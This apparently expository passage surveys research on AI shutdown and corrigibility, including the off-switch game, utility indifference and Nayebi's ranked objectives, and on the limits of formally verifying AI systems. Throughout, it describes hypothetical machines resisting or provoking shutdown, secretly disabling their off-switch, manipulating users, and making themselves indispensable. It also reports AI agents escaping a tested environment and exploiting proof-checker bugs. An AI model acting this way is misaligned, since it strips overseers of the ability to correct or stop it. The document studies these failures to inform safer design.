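Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the machine tries to prevent a button press if the reward for it is too small and tries to provoke one if the reward is too large. Provoking a press could be very dangerous, because a machine that can't reach its own button might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers will press it.

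A reward of 10 works in this example, but the value of the machine's work changes over time. If the machine won a lottery, for instance, it would have more to lose and would resist shutdown again. *Utility indifference*, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, therefore adjusts the reward as the machine goes along. If someone presses the button, the machine gets a shutdown utility U_S, which rewards it for shutting down properly, plus a correction:

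f = E[U_N | button not pressed] − E[U_S | button pressed].

On average the two U_S terms cancel, so the machine's expected utility is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. The off-switch theorem improves on this earlier proposal, whose best result is indifference.

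Indifference also makes the machine plan as if nobody will ever press the button. If it is writing the software for a fleet of construction machines, adding a stop command would take a little extra work and would be useless if nobody ever pressed the button. The machine therefore leaves the command out, no matter how dangerous a shutdown would be without it. The correction f rises by as much as U_S falls, so the machine loses no utility from the damage, and the design fails the fourth criterion.

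The third criterion fails in a stranger way. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N, given that the button isn't pressed, is 10. The correction also gives the machine 10 if the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". In a more realistic setting, such a machine might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down after every outcome except the best.

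They thought calculating the expectations differently might solve the problem with the coin. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyzes a later variant, *causal indifference*. The machine plans both for being told to shut down and for being left alone, and treats the choice between them as something it can't influence. The arm is then pointless, because the coin still has even odds when something else decides whether the button is pressed. The stop command is worth writing, because the machine now prepares for a shutdown. But it still has no reason to make sure that people know enough to press the button at the right time.

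All these methods also need a definition of shutting down. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its cranes. If it had to dismantle everything first, parts of it might need to keep running for days.

### Why useful machines care about their buttons

Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, proved three theorems in 2024 that help explain why the problem is so persistent.

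The first theorem shows that a machine will try to prevent a press of its button if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses it, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome in which someone does. Most of the premises are ordinary principles of sensible choice, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The theorem also assumes that the machine has no objection to the act of tampering with the button itself.

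The second theorem implies that a useful machine will usually have a preference about the button. Suppose a machine looks for facts and can find between zero and five before shutdown, which comes either early or late. There are 36 possible pairs of an early and a late outcome. If the machine always prefers more facts when the shutdown time is the same, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. The theorem assumes that the machine can compare any two outcomes, so that it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal.

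The third theorem concerns patience. Under its premises, a machine that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one will give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before the next period. More patient machines will give up more to control the shutdown button, and most useful work requires some patience.

Thornley's theorems are consistent with the off-switch theorem. Thornley's first theorem assumes that tampering changes only the chance that the switch is pressed, not what happens if the machine keeps running. In the off-switch game, tampering changes both. A hotel booking that Harriet has approved is worth 30 on average, but one made after disabling the switch is worth only 10. Thorstad makes a related point with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but its preference changes when its owner asks it to drop the thing,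 and it does.

Researchers can try to avoid the conclusion by giving up one of the premises. One of Thornley's own proposals is to build machines that compare only outcomes of the same length, so they have no preference about when they shut down. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this can make a machine perform worse, and that the machine treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

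Hudson instead changes how the machine scores its actions. For example, a robot might be heading for a target worth 10, and on the way it must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. Going straight there is worth 10 if the robot refuses any request and 5 if it accepts them. Making a detour to disable the requests is worth 9. Hudson gives the robot a way to refuse requests without lowering its score, then scores each route as if the robot had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Going straight there and accepting now gets the highest score, 10 plus the bonus.

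Hudson proves that, until a correction arrives, a machine with the new goal does as well by the original goal as before. The main technical condition is that an action has the same effects whichever of the two goals the machine holds. This guarantee resembles the "close to the best" standard, but it measures success by the goal the designers wrote, not by what is good for people. If that goal is harmful, the machine will pursue it competently until someone corrects it. The method works for nearly any goal, while the off-switch theorem requires a machine that already aims at the person's utility.

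*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) deliberately abandons the third criterion. It proposes an AI whose goal is its own shutdown, kept in a box that prevents it from reaching the shutdown button. An AI capable of breaking out should shut itself down before anyone builds one capable of serious harm. The proposal's informal theorem is that developers will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities, so it concerns a listed harm. The theorem assumes that every dangerous level of capability is above a level sufficient to escape the box, that capabilities will not jump past this lower level, that the AI will press the button at once, and that developers will not press ahead after it does. These are strong assumptions about AI progress and about people.

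### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a more direct approach. The machine has five separate objectives and adds up its scores on them, with a larger weight for each objective that ranks higher. The setting is a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the machine can also send Harriet messages. The weights in this table are an example:

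| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the person | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 10 |
| Keep the switch working | 0 if its chance of working is unchanged, otherwise down to −1 | 7 |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Avoid side effects | 0 if the machine leaves a list of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 5 |
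| Do the task | Between −B and B | 1 |

Let B be 1, and suppose that any side effect that counts at all scores −0.5 or worse (in Nayebi's notation, c_min = −0.5).

The machine gets 10 points for waiting and −10 for anything else, a difference of 20. The other objectives can offset at most 19 of those points: 12 for telling the truth instead of lying, 5 for avoiding side effects, and 2 for doing the task well instead of badly. The switch objective can't offset any, because a machine that waits already has the best possible score on it. Waiting therefore always scores at least 1 point more than not waiting.

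The proof of deference is essentially that the weights make waiting worth more than everything else combined, so a machine that maximizes the total waits. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine waits because Harriet's decision helps it to serve her, not because anyone rewards it for waiting.

Nayebi's theorem therefore requires no assumption about Harriet's rationality or knowledge. The machine waits even if she often makes mistakes, and it would wait for the toddler in the self-driving car. But the theorem no longer gives any reason to think waiting is good for her. In the file-deletion example, Nayebi's machine would always ask. Unless it can tell Harriet which kind of code it has, she does worse than she would with the best assistant.

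Besides ranking the objectives, Nayebi works out how large the gaps between their weights must be. Weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are in the right order, but the other objectives could cancel waiting's entire 10-point lead. With the weights in the table, a lie loses 12 points and can gain at most 7 elsewhere, so honesty scores at least 5 points higher. A side effect loses at least 2.5 points and can gain at most 2, so avoiding it scores at least 0.5 points higher.

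A reader of Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, doubted that such a ranking could work in practice, because a machine that is never completely certain of satisfying its top objective may spend all its effort on that one and ignore the rest. Nayebi replied that the top four objectives test only the current step, so the machine fully satisfies the first one just by waiting. The reader agreed that this was true of the mathematics, but thought it would be hard to build an AI that was so short-sighted about its safety objectives.

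### How small the error has to be

Developers would probably have to train a machine to recognize lies and side effects, and it would learn this imperfectly. Nayebi therefore proves a bound on the probability of failure. A failure means that the machine acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect that counts. The bound is

Pr(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × objective error),

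where C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three winning margins. Here the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so

C = 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2.

The planning error is how far the machine's behavior falls short of the best possible total score. The objective error is the largest difference between the machine's learned total score and the true one. To guarantee at most one failure in a thousand, the combined error must be no more than 0.001/3.2, or about 0.0003. If the planning error were zero, the objective error could be at most about 0.00008, on a scale where total scores run from −29 to 17.

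(The printed bound is looser than it needs to be. Nayebi measures the planning error against the true objectives, so it already includes any loss from learning them wrongly, and the same argument works without the second term. But someone would still have to know the true objectives to measure the planning error.)

It would be hard to show that a learned objective is this accurate. The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, which developers can estimate by testing a sample of cases, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every possible history of the game, including every message the machine could send. Suppose a learned lie detector is perfect except for one message in a million, where it mistakes a lie for the truth. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004. But on that one message the total score is wrong by 12 points, so the bound on the failure probability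 becomes 3.2 × 4 × 12, or about 154, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A machine that searches for high scores might also find that message.

Testing cannot close this gap on its own. If 10,000 randomly chosen cases reveal no error, developers can be fairly confident that errors occur in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000, but they still don't know how large the worst error could be. In the summary, Nayebi describes success on every rare case in a very large space as intractable and recommends concentrating on the cases that matter most for safety. This advice is sensible, but following it would not establish the theorem's premise. In the 2025 paper, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to measure each objective in current language models. In the workshop version of February 2026, Nayebi drops this claim, says that the results are not a turnkey solution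 for such models, and leaves learning the objectives to future work.

Unlike the other objectives, waiting doesn't need a trained model to judge it, because ordinary software can record whether the machine waited. If developers programmed this objective exactly and forced each of the other four scores to stay within its range, errors in those scores could total at most 26 points. Raising the top weight from 10 to 14 would then make waiting win by at least 2 points, however badly the machine had learned the other objectives. The machine would still need to be good at choosing the move with the highest total. Honesty and the avoidance of side effects can't be scored this way, because someone first has to define truth and harm for the machine.

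Nayebi extends the bound to many rounds, and to machines that build other machines. The fourth criterion then holds because every new machine is assumed to inherit the same five objectives. The other conditions become much stricter. Let γ be the weight the machine gives the next round relative to the current one. Each winning margin must be larger than 58γ/(1 − γ), where 58 is twice the sum of the example weights. Since the smallest margin is 0.5, γ must be below about 0.0085, which means the machine gives the next round less than 1% of the weight it gives the current one. If γ is one half or more, no choice of weights satisfies the condition, and Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards.

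The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. It grows only linearly with the error, as Nayebi's summary emphasizes, but for any γ below one half it more than doubles with each additional round. With γ at 0.005, two rounds raise the multiplier from 3.2 to about 1,300.

### Correctable but harmful, helpful but uncorrectable

A machine that never fails in Nayebi's sense can still make people worse off, because harm that Harriet approves does not count as a failure. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent by giving an example of each without the other.

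In the first example, the machine's action is worth −2 to Harriet and switching the machine off is worth −1. Harriet approves whatever the machine proposes. The machine waits for her decision, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and acts when she says yes. She loses 2 even though the machine meets every criterion that applies to a single round.

In the second case, the action is worth 0.5 and switching off is worth 0. The machine disables its switch without telling Harriet, then acts. Harriet gains 0.5, but she could not have stopped the machine, which would have harmed her if the action had been harmful.

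### When benefit does follow

Two things went wrong for the Harriet who lost 2. She approved an action that was worse than switching off, and switching off was itself harmful. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine is beneficial if three conditions hold, and two of them exclude exactly these problems. By "beneficial" they mean that the person's expected utility is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level. The conditions are:

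- *Obedience*: the machine shuts down whenever Harriet tells it to, and so does any machine it has built.
- *Vigilance*: Harriet tells it to shut down whenever she would be worse off, on average and given what she knows, if it continued.
- *Caution*: shutting the machine down leaves her expected utility at 0 or more.

The proof divides the situations Harriet might face into two groups. In the first, what she knows implies that continuing is worse than shutting down. Vigilance means she asks for a shutdown, and obedience means she gets one. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. She therefore does at least as well overall as if she always shut the machine down, and caution means that always shutting it down is worth at least 0.

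Caution matters because a machine could otherwise avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable. Suppose a machine has taken control of a hospital's power supply, so that letting it run is worth −50 and shutting it down is worth −100. A vigilant Harriet correctly lets it run, but she still loses 50.

Vigilance is a weaker requirement on Harriet than the one in the off-switch theorem. She does not need to know an action's exact value, and she may refuse any number of good actions. The Harriet who refuses every bad hotel and half of the good ones is vigilant, so an assistant that always deferred to her would be beneficial. But the machine in the off-switch game would book without asking her. Deferring can therefore be beneficial even when that machine would not choose to defer.

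The conclusion is modest. Harriet counts as vigilant even if she shuts the machine down every time, and a machine she never lets act counts as beneficial because it leaves her utility at 0.

Nayebi uses this result to connect the five objectives with benefit. The ranked machine is obedient because it always waits and, in Nayebi's game, shuts down when told to. If Harriet is also vigilant and shutting down is harmless, her expected utility is at least 0. A small error does little damage in a single round. With the example weights, a combined error of 0.0003 leads to a worst expected loss of about 0.001.

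The version for many rounds is far weaker. Nayebi notes that it is informative only if the expected task utility in the worst round without a failure is at least B. But B is also the most any round can be worth, so every such round would have to go perfectly. The formula for the permitted error then gives zero, so the theorem as stated guarantees a benefit over many rounds only for a perfect machine.

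Carey and Everitt also show that a machine can do the right thing and still take control away from people. In their example, a chatbot built to keep people talking works out whether a user really wants to continue, manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, and then does the opposite. It stops exactly when it should, but if the user wanted only obedience, they would have been better off with the chatbot shut down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what protects people from this. A machine with both properties remains at least as good as shutting down however the person's wishes change, as long as the person stays vigilant.

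Manipulation is possible even when all three conditions hold. A machine might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant person has no reason to shut the machine down.

Vigilance is the hardest condition to establish. Nayebi assumes that the person is vigilant, while Carey and Everitt make the machine responsible for ensuring it, for example by not deceiving her. In both cases, vigilance depends on Harriet's true utility, as does caution. Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that provably satisfies all three conditions whenever some course of action can, but it needs that utility as an input. Designers who had it could build a machine to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt therefore look to methods that work without knowing the utility, such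 as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or rewarding actions whose effects are small and reversible. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the proof requires the person to be vigilant with probability one.

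## From a proof about a program to a claim about a running system

The theorems about deference and corrigibility describe players in a game, but a deployed system runs software. Computer scientists have been proving properties of software for decades, a practice they call *formal verification*. They prove mathematically, usually with a computer checking every step, that a model of a system meets its *specification*, the exact statement of what the system must or must never do.

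### One proof for every run

Suppose a program fills a water tank. The tank starts empty, and a sensor records how much it holds. In each cycle, the program reads the recorded total and has a pump add 2 units if the total is at most 8. Otherwise it adds nothing. People can draw off any amount of water at any time. The specification requires that the tank never hold more than 10 units.

The program may run for years, and people can draw water in endlessly many patterns, so nobody could test every run. A proof can still cover all of them by using an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and that no single step can make false. Here the invariant is that the tank holds at most 10 units:

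- At the start, the tank holds 0.
- If it holds at most 8, pumping brings it to at most 10. If it holds more than 8, the program adds nothing.
- Drawing water only lowers the total.

Therefore, if the invariant is true before a step, it is still true afterward. Since it is true at the start, it is true after any number of steps. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe this as the usual shape of a safety proof. Each part of the proof concerns one state or one step, so an engineer can establish it from the code without following any run to its end.

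A proof sometimes needs a stronger invariant than the property people care about. If nobody draws any water, the total goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and is never 7. But "the total is not 7" is not an invariant, because a tank that held 5 would hold 7 one step later. The proof needs the stronger property that the total is always even.

### Three ways to flood the room

The tank can overflow while the proof remains perfectly valid.

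Suppose the sensor sticks at 8. The program then keeps adding 2 units every cycle, and the proof's assumption that the recorded total equals the true total no longer holds. If engineers know the sensor is never off by more than 1 unit, they can use that weaker premise instead. A reading of 8 could then mean the tank holds 9 units, and adding 2 would bring it to 11, so they have to lower the program's threshold to 7. The new proof covers sensor errors of up to 1 unit, but it still doesn't cover a stuck sensor.

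Or suppose the tank really holds only 9 units. The program meets its specification but the tank overflows, because whoever wrote the specification had the wrong capacity.

Finally, suppose the building's owner installs a second pump with its own copy of the program. Both copies read 8, both add 2, and the tank holds 12. Each copy has a valid proof, but the proof assumed that nothing else was adding water.

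### No method certifies every safe program

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether that program is safe. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

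The same is true of flooding. For any program M, we can write a controller that first runs M with the pump off and then, if M ever stops, leaves the pump on for good. This controller floods the tank exactly when M stops. A tool that could sort all controllers into safe and unsafe ones could therefore also determine which programs stop, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this point. If a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether that program has the property. Properties of the program's text, such as being under 100 lines long, are still easy to check.

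Several papers from 2026 apply these results to AI. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens. But if every approval must rest on machine-checkable evidence, no rulebook can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. One example program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would settle a problem that was still open in November 2026.

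Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot be used to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it can't approve this one, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden operation. This argument proves that the program is safe, but it assumes that the rulebook makes no mistakes, which cannot be proved using the rulebook alone.

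A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period. However, a gatekeeper that is always right must spend roughly that long on some programs, so it can't always be faster than a trial run in a sealed environment. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a gatekeeper could check every state a machine can be in, but even 100 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰ states, too many to check one by one.

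In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were rare and came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a gatekeeper that has to judge code from a capable AI system, which might be looking for such weaknesses.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

A checker is *sound* if it never approves an unsafe system, *complete* if it approves every safe one, and *tractable* if the time it needs grows only moderately (technically, polynomially) with the size of the problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no checker can be all three for AI systems general enough to carry out any computation. Simple checkers show how each pair is possible:

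| Checker | Sound? | Complete? | Tractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves everything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tries every state of a finite machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approves a program only if a valid proof comes with it | Yes | No | Yes, if the proof is short |

Verified software relies on checkers that require a proof. They reject some safe programs, but this matters little to a designer who can write a different program for the same job.

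Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but says that this takes exponential time in the worst case, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly (P ≠ PSPACE). That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, but this is still enough for the three-way trade-off. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide whether a property holds on every possible finite configuration.

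The paper also proves that, for systems that rewrite themselves, no general procedure can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. It concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The proof does not support a conclusion that broad. Suppose the pump's program may change its own threshold, but only after checking that the new number is at most 8. It can go on changing its behavior forever, and the tank will never hold more than 10 units. The invariant is now that the tank holds at most 10 units *and* the threshold is at most 8. The theorem concerns procedures that have to judge every program, under a modification rule that makes at least one safe program unsafe. It does apply to a system that may rewrite itself without restriction, which is the paper's main concern.

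An attacker might also rewrite the agent. Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds requires every new machine to inherit the same five objectives, so it no longer holds if someone overwrites them. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every modified agent in every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that idles while it runs another program and misbehaves if that program stops, much like the controller that floods the tank.

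Nayebi's answer is to check only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that a fast randomized procedure can then decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. This claim looks too strong. An agent could receive a random string of bits and misbehave only if the string solves a certain logic puzzle. If only one string in 2¹⁰⁰ solves it, random tests will almost certainly miss it. A fast procedure that caught every such agent would also determine which puzzles have solutions, and most computer scientists think no fast procedure can do that.

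The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that every sound proof system has a complexity threshold such that it can never prove, for any record of an AI system's behavior, that the record both complies with a policy and exceeds the threshold. If it could, a short program could search for the first such proof and print the record, so the record's complexity would be below the threshold.

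Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity does not follow. A log of a million random-looking tank levels is very complex, but a simple program can still check that each level is at most 10. The proof system can't establish how complex the log is, but nobody needs to know that to prevent an overflow.

### Choosing a system that has a proof

Kang and Kim call it a misreading to think these results forbid safety proofs. The results show that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, as the pump shows. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure can decide every mathematical question.

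For any given theory, some safe programs cannot be proved safe in it, so a team that builds a system first and looks for a proof afterwards may never find one. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system so that it can be proved safe before anyone deploys it. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" have the same goal.

Better AI does not remove the need for this. A modern AI system can propose attacks on a program, and ordinary software can test each one. A single successful attack proves the program unsafe, but even after a million attacks fail, the next may succeed, as happened when AI agents escaped from a tested environment in 2026. Kang and Kim prove that any such search that stops after a set number of attempts will miss infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI is at proposing attacks. But AI systems can also search for proofs of safety, and one valid proof is enough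 because it covers every run, no matter who or what found it.

### Four conditions outside the proof

Suppose that a team has such a proof and that a proof checker has accepted it. According to Kang and Kim, it guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if four further conditions hold:

1. The checker is sound, which for a proof checker means that it accepts only valid proofs.
2. The theory in which the proof is written is consistent, so that nobody can prove a contradiction in it.
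3. The formal definition of safety captures what people mean by safety.
4. The description of the system is faithful, so that the deployed system can do nothing that the model can't.

The proof itself establishes none of these.

The proof language Lean checks proofs with a core program called the kernel. The Lean (2026) release notes for July 22 describe a soundness bug in the kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to pass off a fake proof of any statement. The bug changed little in practice because such a program could already fake proofs in cruder ways.

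A more serious one followed within days. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it only because of a different kernel bug. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, in an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had an unrelated one. Kumar demonstrated that a single false proof could exploit both bugs at once, according to Lean's notes for July 28.

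In September the developers fixed three more flaws that allowed false proofs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported the flaws after using the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes, nanoda had also accepted one of these false proofs. The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a function for cutting up text, and the kernel was not at fault.

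Someone writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to trigger any of these bugs. The three from September, for example, all needed deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, and an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted may be one. Kang and Kim suggest rechecking each proof with an independent checker, proving the checker itself correct, or keeping it small enough for people to inspect.

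The consistency of the theory is much less of a worry. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including false claims of safety. But if a consistent theory proves that no run ever goes wrong, that claim is true. Suppose a theory proved that the tank never overflows, but in fact it overflows at step 37 of some run. Calculating that run step by step within the theory would prove that the tank does overflow, so the theory would contradict itself. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so consistency remains an assumption. But every proof in the theory relies on that assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for about a century.

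A wrong definition of safety is more likely, and the tank that held only 9 units is a simple case. A subtler case is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any file under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

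### Programs, models and the world

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, addresses the fourth condition. Smith asked what it would have meant to prove the American missile warning system of 1960 correct. That system had mistaken a moonrise for a massive missile attack (Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). A proof could have shown that the program raised the alarm exactly when its specification required. If the specification had not accounted for the moon, the alarm would have been correct by that standard. Smith argued that a program is proved correct against a model, and that the proof does not show how the model relates to the world.

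The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988, arguing that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs. Mathematicians can reason with certainty about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. Many computer scientists objected fiercely because they took his argument as an attack on the whole idea of verifying programs.

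Fetzer was right that no proof can provide certainty about a physical machine. A structural engineer's calculation that assumes rigid beams gives no certainty either, but engineers still calculate before they build. It is more useful for them to ask how many premises remain unproven and whether anyone can check them.

The developers of seL4 have answered that question for their own software. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code meets its specification, and on some processors the proof extends to the binary code that the machine runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted:

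- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code have put the kernel into the right initial state.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape.

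The developers say that the last of these is false, because the model leaves out timing. The secrecy proof therefore covers only the channels in the model, a limit similar to the one Russell warned about in cryptography. The developers also admit that in one area, how the kernel itself accesses memory, people have to trust that the team found all the necessary conditions.

Still, someone who wants to trust seL4 can concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to start with these assumptions, since they are much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the logic or the proof checker.

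### Where verified software still fails

Evidence from other projects supports this advice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which follow a protocol to coordinate. The study found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Many were serious, and some crashed servers.

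All 16 bugs were at the boundary between the verified parts and everything else. Fonseca and colleagues, as quoted by Faria (2017) on a system safety mailing list, place them in the specifications, in the "shim layer" that connects the verified code to the operating system and network, and in auxiliary tools. They spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT course notes on the paper, adds that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. The study covered only three systems, so it can't show how often verified software fails.

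*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result from a 2026 test of lean-zip. An AI agent was told to attack the code after its theorems and documentation had been removed, so that the agent would not know anyone had verified it. The agent ran the library about 106 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run, and Lean's release notes for April 14 list a fix. It also crashed the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which nobody had verified, with a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes in size.

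In both cases the proofs established what had been claimed for them. The failures came from wrong specifications, unverified code and supporting software, all of which someone applying Kang and Kim's conditions would check.

### Neural networks

Nobody writes out the rules that a neural network follows, which makes it harder to prove things about. In a very small network, however, the method is much the same as before. Suppose a network with a single unit decides how much water to add. When the tank holds r units, it adds

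max(0, 4 − r/2).

If r is below 8, the network adds 4 − r/2, so the tank ends up with 4 + r/2, which is less than 8. If r is 8 or more, the network adds nothing. In both cases, a tank that held at most 10 still holds at most 10.

Each further unit of this kind can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of this size by ruling out most of the cases without trying them. The networks advised aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property the team verified was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

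Researchers can handle much larger networks if they accept a weaker guarantee. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues added random noise to photographs and took a vote among a network's answers. They used the votes to calculate, with high confidence, how much someone would have to alter a photograph to change the result. For 49% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, the network's answer was correct and provably stayed the same under any change below a small fixed size.

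Hasan's account of the field in 2026 still describes guarantees that hold under specified conditions. Researchers judge these guarantees by how large a network they can handle and how many cases they cover. The properties are narrow, such as those about a few sensor readings or the pixels of a picture. A similar proof about a large language model would have to cover billions of learned numbers. It would also need a formal definition of a harmful reply that worked for every conversation, which nobody has.

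Where harm depends on something simple, engineers can avoid verifying the network. The network outputs an amount of water to add, and a few lines of ordinary code reduce it to what the tank has room for. The invariant then holds whatever the network outputs. But as Kang and Kim point out, such a guard can only limit commands that pass through it. The engineers therefore also have to show that the network has no other way to fill the tank, such as switching on a second pump.

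## Proposals for guarantees about deployed AI, and the case against them

A few lines of ordinary code can stop a neural network from flooding a tank, because overflow is easy to define and engineers understand pumps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that drive cars, run data centers or diagnose diseases. Unlike the theorems about games, the proposal is about deployed systems. The paper's 17 authors include Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

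### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Every design in the Guaranteed Safe AI family has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, it might state that the pump adds at most 2 units per cycle and that people only take water out. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, such as never having more than 10 units in the tank. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

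The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each action the network proposes before allowing it to take effect.

Some properties can be proved without a model of the world. For example, engineers can prove from the software alone that a chatbot never prints a certain word. But whether the chatbot's advice will injure someone depends on what happens outside the computer, so a proof that it won't has to include a model of the world.

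Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, engineers can be fairly confident that it fails fewer than about three times per million miles, but only while traffic stays the same. If other drivers learn that the car always yields and start cutting in front of it, the test results no longer apply.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

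| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
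| Verifier (0–10) | No numerical guarantee | Software that searches automatically for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8, which can report after a limited time how much it has left unchecked. One system can mix levels. For example, engineers might describe a car's sensors very rigorously and the pedestrians around it much more loosely.

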